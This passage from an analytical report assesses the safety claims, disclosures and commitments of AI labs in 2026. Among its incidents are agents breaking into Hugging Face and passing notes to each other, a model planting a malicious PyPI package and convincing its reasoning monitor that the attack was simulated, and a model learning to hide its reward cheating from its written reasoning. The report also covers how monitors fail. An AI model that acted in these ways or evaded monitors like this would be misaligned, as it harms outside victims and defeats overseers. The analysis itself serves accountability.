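The calculation also assumes that the outsider follows a single departing researcher to see whether they speak. In practice, people notice the critics and don't count the others. Suppose ten researchers leave, all are free to speak, and each decides independently whether to do so. At least one will almost certainly criticise the lab if it ignored the team, but there is also a 97% chance that at least one will if the lab heeded it. Learning only that somebody complained would therefore raise the probability that the lab ignored the team from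 50% to 51%. To learn more, an outsider would need to know how many of the ten complained, and journalists rarely report how many people left without complaining.

People who leave are an unrepresentative sample of staff, because unhappy people leave more often and the unhappiest are the most likely to write about it. Critics may therefore describe their own experience honestly and still give a misleading picture of the team's. This bias makes the labs look worse, while gag terms and the fear of losing equity make them look better, and there is no good way to tell how far these effects cancel out.

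Departures can also influence one another. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's readiness for very powerful AI, gave her colleague Miles Brundage's departure as one of her reasons for leaving, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. Brundage had said he thought he could be more effective outside the company, which isn't quite a complaint. Two linked departures are weaker evidence than two separate ones. For the same reason, the letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni should count as less than three independent testimonies. Gizmodo joked in July 2026 about how often OpenAI loses its safety leaders. The turnover is high enough to be worth asking about, but a list of names doesn't show why each person left.

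Motives are also often mixed. In February 2026, the same week Sharma's letter was in the news, an OpenAI researcher resigned over the company's advertising plans. NPR reports that the attack on Hugging Face contributed to a resignation at Anthropic in September, although the agents in that attack belonged to OpenAI. Both people had serious concerns, but neither case is good evidence of how an employer treated its safety team. After Robinson's essay, some readers online demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. That would help, though it could either strengthen or weaken a critic's credibility. A critic who still holds stock is hurting their own finances, which makes the criticism more credible. One who has sold everything has less to lose by being frank, but may simply have been tired of working.

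Statements by current employees avoid some of these problems. On July 28, 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, staff of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development when necessary. More than a thousand people signed, including 394 from OpenAI, according to Korbak and colleagues. That is too many to be only a disgruntled few. The number of signatures also gave each signer some protection, because a company can't easily fire 394 people.

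But the signers were asking for a rule that would bind every lab, and Altman backed a slowdown in September. An employee could sign while believing that their own company listened to its safety team more than any other lab did. The letter is strong evidence that many people inside the labs think the industry is moving too fast, but it is weak evidence about any single team's influence. It also makes it less likely that OpenAI carried out the October firings to punish support for a slower pace, since the company could have chosen from hundreds of other supporters.

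### Company policies and the law

Whistleblowing rules are supposed to let staff raise concerns without resigning. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. It did so after the scandal over its exit agreements. The policy forbids retaliation against employees who report concerns in good faith, provides an anonymous hotline and confirms employees' right to go to government agencies. In its May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to let staff report possible breaches of that policy anonymously and to protect those who did from retaliation.

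Google and Meta have company-wide codes of conduct that forbid retaliation. These are useful, but the companies wrote them with ordinary corporate misconduct in mind, such as fraud and harassment, and an engineer worried about a model's behaviour may not be able to point to a broken rule. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI said its employees could raise concerns with government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. The "imminent" condition is hard to meet, since most safety-team findings are warnings about later models.

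A company's policy against retaliation also has a weakness because the company decides whether retaliation has taken place. OpenAI had such a policy in October 2026 and says it complied.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives court-enforceable rights to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for reporting that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if it turns out to be wrong.

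Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send each person who uses it a monthly update on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Such a channel could have been used for the warnings of May and June 2026, which never reached the leaders handling the incident, but only if somebody had thought an agent's note about a missing file was serious enough to report.

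The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but it does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. It would therefore probably not protect what Korbak told METR, however important the subject, unless he had raised the same matter with his managers or the authorities. The threshold of catastrophic risk also excludes many reasonable concerns, such as a rushed test or a misleading sentence in a system card, unless the conduct breaks the law's other requirements.

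Balesni might have a better argument, since he was discussing the loss of monitorability with board members and executives. He would have to show that he had reported a danger of the kind the law describes, and that the report contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate reasons. To do this, it would have to tell a court what information he had mishandled and which policy he had broken, details it has so far declined to make public.

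On October 31, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and to keep a pause on its models until independent oversight exists, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Altman is free to ignore the request, but a judge hearing a claim under SB 53 could order the company to stop retaliating and pay the employee's legal fees.

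## When is a blog post or a voluntary safeguard good evidence?

After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published long accounts of their mistakes and new protections. A careless lab could have written similar accounts, so readers need a way to judge what they prove. Economists have studied this kind of problem for half a century, and their answer depends more on what a dishonest speaker would gain or lose by doing the same thing than on whether the speaker is honest.

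### Cheap talk

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel imagined one person who knows a fact and another who has to act on it. The speaker can say anything without penalty, and the listener can't check it. Economists now call this cheap talk. The listener can still learn something from it if the two people want roughly the same outcome.

Suppose the danger of a new model could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The public wants to worry exactly as much as the danger warrants, while the lab wants it to worry 10 points less. Precise reports would not stay credible, because a lab with a danger of 50 would report 40, readers would learn to add 10, and the lab would start reporting 30.

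A coarse report can still be credible, though. Suppose labs state only whether the danger is above or below 70. Readers who hear "below" assume 35, the middle of that range, and readers who hear "above" assume 85. A lab at exactly 70 wants them to assume 60, which is 25 points from either figure, so it gains nothing by lying. A lab at 80 wants them to assume 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it truthfully reports "above." But if labs wanted the public to worry at least 25 points less than it should, no message would be credible.

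The alarming message is also more informative, since it narrows the danger to a range of 30 points, while the reassuring message leaves a range of 70. By this reasoning, readers of OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) should give more weight to the admission that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity than to the claim that it was "our most aligned model to date". The reasoning fails if a lab wants its model to seem dangerous, and therefore powerful, as some critics suspect.

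### Costly signals

Actions can be more convincing than words. Michael Spence showed why in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), a paper on how employers can recognise able workers before hiring them. If able people find a degree easier to earn, a degree can identify them even if the course teaches nothing useful. This works only as long as less able people find the effort of earning a degree too great for the salary it would bring.

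The same condition applies to labs. An act separates careful labs from careless ones if the benefit of being believed is more than what a careful lab gives up by doing it, but less than what a careless lab would give up. If the burden is the same for both kinds of lab, either both will do it or neither will, however large the burden is.

In an example with invented figures, being believed is worth $100 million to a lab, and admitting outside evaluators costs any lab $20 million in staff time and delays. A careless lab also has a 50% chance of being exposed by the evaluators and losing $300 million. That adds an expected loss of $150 million, for a total expected cost of $170 million, so the careless lab refuses the evaluators. The careful lab pays $20 million for a benefit worth $100 million, so it admits them. Outsiders can then reasonably trust the lab that admitted evaluators.

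Suppose both labs had the right to delete passages from the evaluators' report, and this cut the chance of exposure to 10%. The careless lab's expected loss would fall to $30 million and its total cost to $50 million. It would then invite the evaluators too, and outsiders could no longer tell from their presence which lab is careful.

The careless lab breaks even at a 27% chance of exposure, where its expected cost of $20 million plus $300 million times that chance equals the $100 million it gains from being believed. If being believed were worth $200 million, perhaps because the lab was about to sell shares to the public, the chance would have to exceed 60%, and the 50% that deterred the careless lab before would no longer be enough. Deletions can lower the chance of exposure, and so can a short visit or a narrow scope, such as the seven days of agent activity that OpenAI set for the outside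 review of the Hugging Face attack.

Spence's reasoning assumes that people know their own ability, but a careless lab may not know that it is careless. Its executives might confidently invite evaluators and then be surprised by a poor result. The invitation shows that a lab expects to pass, which is useful evidence but doesn't guarantee that it will.

When a company has actually done something, it helps to ask what the company gave up, whether an outsider could tell if its description of the action were false, and whether it could quietly undo the action.

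### OpenAI's monitoring and its pause

OpenAI's new monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of the text it writes. They pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

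The extra computing power for this monitoring is expensive, but it would cost a careless lab just as much. The 30-minute rule may be a better signal because a lab with badly behaved agents would have to stop more runs and lose much more work than a lab whose agents seldom attack anything. The rule also reverses the default of June 27, when on-call staff let a suspicious evaluation continue.

All this holds only if OpenAI follows the rule, and outsiders can't tell whether it does. The company has not promised to publish how many severe alerts it receives or how many runs it pauses. The phrase "expected to" allows exceptions. OpenAI could also raise the threshold for a severe alert without outsiders noticing, though staff would notice, which is some protection.

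The version of the monitor that OpenAI built into Astra for customers is easier to check. If it stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before continuing, and tasks that run through other companies' software simply stop. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and the irritation this causes customers is a real drawback for the company. These interruptions show customers that the monitor exists, but not whether it would catch an agent trying to avoid it.

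The pause in training was more expensive. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while competitors were launching new models every few weeks. Whether a careless lab would have done the same depends on why OpenAI stopped. OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to halt development of a model that reached the Critical level, and Fortune (2026) reported the company saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The pause is stronger evidence if OpenAI was keeping that written promise despite the expense than if it was reacting to agents having just taken over part of its research systems, since almost any company would stop to repair systems in that state.

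The dates suggest that OpenAI paused to make the repairs. It announced the two-week pause on August 18 in the past tense, so the pause had probably begun by August 4. OpenAI dates its judgment that Astra might be Critical to August 7. Staff may have suspected this earlier, and OpenAI cited both Astra and the repairs in its announcement. But in its September post, OpenAI also places the pause after the Hugging Face incident and says it was meant to harden the training infrastructure.

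Outsiders could not have observed the training stop, and a company can end a pause whenever it likes. On August 26 OpenAI wrote that its largest planned run "remains on hold". It restarted the run two days later and disclosed this on September 1. The four-day delay in disclosure was short, and OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing the restart at all, but anyone who quoted the August 26 post that weekend was repeating a claim that was no longer true.

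### Anthropic's criticism of itself

In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew its July claim that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. The company conceded that it had relied too heavily on the model's own account of its beliefs, and that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

Another admission concerned the monitors it had built since. When Anthropic ran them on the old records, those that review a model's written reasoning after the event missed the worst incident, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated had persuaded the monitor too. (Other new monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably.)

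In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of add-on code for Python. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic published the transcript, so readers can compare the company's interpretation with what the model wrote and did. Anthropic can't take the transcript back once people have copied it. A lab with worse records would have more to lose from such a release, so publishing it comes close to meeting Spence's condition.

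The release covers one of the seven runs in the four incidents, though Anthropic chose the run that worried it most. Much of the analysis also rests on experiments that outsiders can't repeat. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model partway through the transcript, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether it still attacked. They also examined its internal activity. Both methods require access to the model without its usual protections, which METR may get but the public won't.

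Some observers doubt that these admissions hurt the labs. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins calls OpenAI's July post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst's mocking paraphrase of Anthropic's July post: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." If frightening stories attract customers, a careless lab would be as willing to publish them as a careful one.

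That suspicion is reasonable about the July posts, whose headlines were about models powerful enough to break into companies. It fits the September assessment less well, because few customers want an agent that reasons its way into ignoring evidence of harm and can persuade its monitor to ignore it too. But Anthropic's harshest findings concern a model it has since improved on, and it is easier to criticise an older product. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which is still a worrying rate.

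### Google's training mistake

Many of the labs' safeguards involve reading a model's written reasoning, which works only if the model writes down what it is doing. If training penalises a model for mentioning that it is cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

On October 13, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) disclosed that Google had made this mistake in one training run, accidentally applying a penalty for cheating to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quoted on the forum LessWrong. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the model's answers rose by 26%. The share of its cheating that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during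 the run. If the amount of cheating also rose by 26%, a monitor that read only the reasoning would have gone from missing about 11 cases in 100 to missing about 46 in 126. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

Google risked fairly little by admitting its mistake, because the run was small and Google used it in no product. Anthropic had also admitted a similar mistake six weeks earlier. According to Anthropic, its staff found that "a fraction of runs" had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning, and in April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month to fix this and other faults. The public learned of this on August 31. Anthropic's admission was more awkward than Google's because the faults were in the system it used to train its products, but it was also vaguer, whereas Google measured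 the damage.

Outsiders can't check Google's figures without the training records, but researchers could apply the same penalty to a freely available model and see whether it also learns to cheat silently. That would test the lesson, which is what other labs most need, but not whether Google described its own run accurately. Google could replace the report on its website at any time, but Cheng copied the central passage within days.

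Cheng also pointed out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which nobody knew when Google released it because the test for it did not exist yet. Google could not have disclosed this, since even a completely candid lab can report only what it has thought to measure.

### The changing scores of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, withdrew it, and republished it by about 5 p.m. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared copies saved by an internet archive and found that some of the scores had changed. A few changed again the next day.

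| Score | 2:23 p.m., September 3 | About 5:20 p.m. | Evening of September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own test of writing software exploits | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hard mathematics | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, hard mathematics | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

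Astra's mathematics score stayed at 97.6%, so for a while its lead over Fable 5.1 grew from about 10 points to about 20. Not every change helped OpenAI, since two of Anthropic's models gained on a health test and Sol's higher exploit score made Astra's improvement look smaller.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the tools around it and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance customers could get. It was also considering returning Sol's exploit score to 5.5%, because the higher figure came from a level of reasoning that it doesn't sell. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, thought late changes were normal because the set-up often changes in the last days before a launch.

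This explanation is plausible for some of the numbers. For the hallucination rate, its plausibility depends on how many questions the test contains. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 4.2% and 2% about once in twenty comparisons if the test had 500 questions, but almost never if it had 5,000. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy noted that the system card doesn't give the number. The swing in Fable's mathematics score is harder to explain as noise in OpenAI's runs, because it was nearly 10 points and labs usually take competitors' scores from published leaderboards.

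OpenAI's explanation for the withdrawal also changed. It first blamed a fault in its publishing software, then an internet outage, and finally said the reason was unrelated to the scores but could not be disclosed. None of this proves that anyone manipulated the results, but a customer who read the page at half past five saw half the hallucination rate shown at three o'clock, and only the archive confirms that the page displayed both figures. Chen wants companies to state what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. OpenAI had done something similar in July, when it added dated updates to its first post on the Hugging Face attack.

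### Posts as a record

The archive copies also illustrate the best argument for taking posts seriously, which is that a post costs nothing to write but a false one can be expensive later. With the invented figures used earlier, a careless lab that gains $100 million by being believed and loses $300 million if caught will lie unless the chance of getting caught exceeds one in three. Precise wording, archives, reporters and staff who know the truth all raise that chance.

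Reporters used such a record in the summer of 2026. Three days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, executives at other AI companies were demanding details. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promised to "publish a technical report of our learnings for everyone", without giving a date. OpenAI published the report a month later, and Axios used it the same day to show that the company had missed several warnings. OpenAI might have published the report without the promise, but once it had promised, reporters would have covered a failure to publish.

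Promises to publish are particularly easy to check because anyone can see that a document is missing. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) found no model card for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and noted that the company had publicly promised, including at a summit in Seoul, to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Google replied that it had tested the model before release.

Old posts can also help readers see when a company has changed its account of past events. In March 2025 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" in a new post about its approach to safety. He was referring to its account of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released cautiously, in stages, in 2019. Brundage argued that the new account favoured releasing models unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported. Readers could judge for themselves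 because OpenAI had publicly explained its caution at the time of the release.

Staff can also cite what a company has put on record. When Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's board committee after losing their jobs, one of their three requests was that the company keep its earlier promise about access for evaluators. Similarly, an engineer who stops an expensive run could now point to OpenAI's published 30-minute rule. A lawyer could also use the rule in court to argue that OpenAI knew what a reasonable precaution looked like.

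But a company that expects lawyers to study every post has a reason to write vaguer ones. Hutchins remarked that if he had committed felony hacking, his press release "would have been written by lawyers, not my marketing team". A post written by lawyers would probably have contained fewer facts as well as fewer boasts.

A company can also avoid making the promise. In November 2026, Cheng noticed that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which publicly lists some of the company's highest-priority goals, contained no goal for alignment. Or a company can openly replace a promise with a weaker one, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its pledge to pause.

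## Do companies keep their voluntary safety commitments?

Since 2023, leading AI companies have made written safety promises to the Biden White House, to the British and South Korean governments and to President Trump. Most have also published safety frameworks. Researchers who compared the promises with the companies' conduct found that companies usually keep the ones that take little effort and are easy to see. Outsiders can't check much of the rest, and companies have tended to rewrite the most demanding promises before having to keep them.

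### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The first was to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. Others covered sharing information about dangers, reporting publicly on each model's abilities and limits, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House set no penalties and created no way to monitor compliance.

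In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Meta scored 66.7% and Apple 13.3%. The average was 53%.

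A zero in this study doesn't mean that a company broke its word. It means that the researchers found no public document showing that it had kept it, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could have excellent security and say nothing about it, for good reasons. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. (Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure fits their other results, since no company scored above two-thirds and eleven scored nothing.)

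The results on individual questions are more informative than the totals. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, information they also use to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had agreed to share private information with the government, and no company got credit for helping citizens understand the technology.

One question was whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal mainly with misuse of its products. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and document that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, did so, which means that OpenAI, the top scorer overall, missed the point. But Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, nine months before the study's cut-off, so a document describing an empowered team is poor evidence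 that the team still has many members or any power.

Some of the scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-made sound and pictures, but half of them passed automatically because they made no models that produce either. The scoring also involved a lot of judgment. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of them. Wang and colleagues call this agreement substantial, but about half the final answers were yes, so two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time.

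Compliance was harder to judge because the text that the first seven companies signed covered only models more powerful than any then available. A company could technically have kept every promise by building nothing better than GPT-4. The study also can't separate the effect of the promises from what companies would have done anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%, although both groups had more than 15 months to produce documents. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's existing business better.

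### Seoul, and the quality of the promises

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including the five best-known frontier labs, went further by agreeing to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

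It is easy to tell when a company hasn't published a framework. When the deadline came, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded all sixteen companies and found that ten had fallen short of at least part of the promise, including Meta, Mistral and xAI. Its highest grade was a B-. The grades are one group's opinion, based mostly on the policies as written, and some of the companies simply published late. xAI, for example, had only a draft in February and finished its framework in August. The deadline seems to have had some effect, since twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025.

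The contents of the frameworks are less encouraging. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of what individual frameworks lack is therefore something that at least one AI company had already agreed to do.

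The gap was widest in governance, where a company that copied the best of its peers would have scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit. Only Anthropic described a role like an executive risk officer in detail. Governance should be one of the easier parts to fix because companies can borrow practices from banks without first solving a research problem. The low scores are therefore hard to blame on how new the field is.

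Stelling and her colleagues work, or worked, at SaferAI, a nonprofit that proposed the ideal framework behind the criteria, so a low score partly measures disagreement with SaferAI. They also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, so a company that wrote a thorough policy and ignored it would score well. Their finding about wording is more useful for judging conduct. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often qualify commitments to the most important actions, including pausing development, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a company kept its commitment.

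### Indexes of disclosure and of safety

Researchers at Stanford University have scored AI developers since 2023 on how much they disclose about their models and business. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that in the December 2025 edition, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last.

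Part of the decline comes from changes in how transparency was measured. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* changed its questions in 2025 and raised the standard for earning a point, so Meta's score of 31 and its earlier 60 come from different tests. Its researchers also had to gather the information themselves for six companies that sent no report, including Anthropic and xAI. But the scoring changes don't explain why Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model.

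Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the company's results item by item. The first 29 items ask about training data and computing power, the subjects on which a company has the most to hide from competitors. OpenAI earned one point on them, for explaining how website owners can keep its crawler out. It disclosed nothing on the 29th item, which asks how much computing power each team gets. The answer would have settled part of the argument over its pledge of 20% of computing power for safety.

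The *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute is broader. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. Anthropic earned the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The table shows the index scores beside the White House scores. The index uses the American grading scale, on which an A is 4.

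| Company | Kept its 2023 promises (Wang and colleagues) | Safety Index, December 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 76.7% | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 66.7% | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 1.17 | 0.65 |

The letter grades make some of the changes look larger than they are. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, which could easily result from one reviewer grading slightly more harshly. xAI's score fell too far to be explained that way.

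Both studies rank the companies in a similar order, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the researchers relied largely on the same public documents. The index also sorts safety frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI. If a company has described its practices too favourably, every scorecard is likely to repeat the error, and the Future of Life Institute accepts that it must assume the companies' official reports are truthful. When the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, OpenAI's agents had been passing notes for three weeks, but the reviewers had no way to know this.

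The institute also campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, so it is not a neutral examiner. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. The reviewers chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. The grades still have some value, but the evidence in the appendices is more useful. A reader who cares about whistleblowing but not superintelligence can look up the whistleblowing indicator.

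### How a pledge changes

The reviewers' most serious charge in 2026 was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to stop on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. They also noted that from 2024 to 2026 the same four companies had gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models.

Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism because its original promise was the clearest. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pausing training "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". The policy allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024, Anthropic had added a footnote saying that it might lower its required safeguards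 if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved many of the strictest measures into the industry recommendations. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

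Other labs had already made their promises depend on competitors:

| Lab | Earlier promise | Later condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: it would not deploy a model whose risk stayed "high" after safeguards, or develop further one whose risk stayed "critical" | April 2025: it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
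| Google DeepMind | May 2024: if safeguards were not ready, it would put deployment or development on hold or take other measures | February 2025: its adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
| Meta | None before its first framework | February 2025: its thresholds apply to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that rival models already pose may not count |

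The companies have given reasons. Besides its worry about pausing while less careful competitors went ahead, Anthropic said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could achieve the strongest security without government help. Google DeepMind argued that some protections do society little good unless every lab with a dangerous model adopts them. OpenAI said that before using its exception, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

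The argument about competitors is persuasive for some dangers. If five labs sell models that can help design a weapon, a sixth lab protects almost nobody by withholding its own. The argument is much less persuasive for a model that might break out of its developer's computers, because each lab that trains such a model adds a separate chance of an escape. The victims of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would have been no safer if a competitor's agents had been just as poorly contained.

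Measuring danger against competitors can also weaken safety standards over time. Suppose several labs each consider a new model acceptable if it is no more than 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on sale. Every release could satisfy this rule, but after ten releases, each 10% riskier than the last, the riskiest model would be about 2.6 times as dangerous as at the start. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening. No framework specifies when a lab should object to such a trend, although a lab could reply that it would notice and object anyway.

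A change to a safety policy can be an improvement. Anthropic wrote the first version of its policy before anyone had tried to run a lab under such rules, and some of its requirements were probably misguided. In version 3.0, the company also promised to publish a roadmap and regular reports on its models' risks, and to have outsiders review some of the reports. Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has published a document than whether it would have paused. But to tell whether a change improves or weakens a policy, they need a list of what changed and why, and Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification.

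Changing a promise shortly before it would bind is harder to excuse. The 2023 promise to pause was meant to bind Anthropic when it would later be tempted not to, and Anthropic already knew it had competitors. The Seoul commitment makes no exception for what competitors do. The companies could argue that they are still keeping it, because each decides which risks are intolerable and could say that a risk has become tolerable because its competitors already run it. The wording allows that reading, but the commitment would then constrain them very little.

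In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all these statements depended on other companies in several countries stopping at the same time, on terms everyone could verify. No company offered to go first, and none said what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide. OpenAI's two-week halt that August shows that a lab will sometimes stop alone, although OpenAI had just lost control of part of its own systems.

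### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk for xAI, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

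The companies agreed to four steps but set no dates. They added some dates when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3. The table combines the accord with the deadlines that Stan (2026) reported on December 6 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Step in the accord | What the companies agreed in December | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking | Announce a roadmap and timeline | December 31, 2026 |
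| | Have minimum internal standards in place | January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team | December 31, 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one | December 31, 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports | "Aim" to hold a meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

On paper, this is close to the three lines of defense that banks use, with an outside auditor added, and it would fill some of the governance gaps that SaferAI found. It was also sensible to mention hacking specifically after the summer's incidents. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

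Nobody can fine or expel a company that ignores the accord. Duball notes that Trump called it "morally binding". He was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Critics quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) objected to the accord's vague language and heavy reliance on self-policing. The Associated Press also noted that the companies were already taking, or had already promised, some of the steps.

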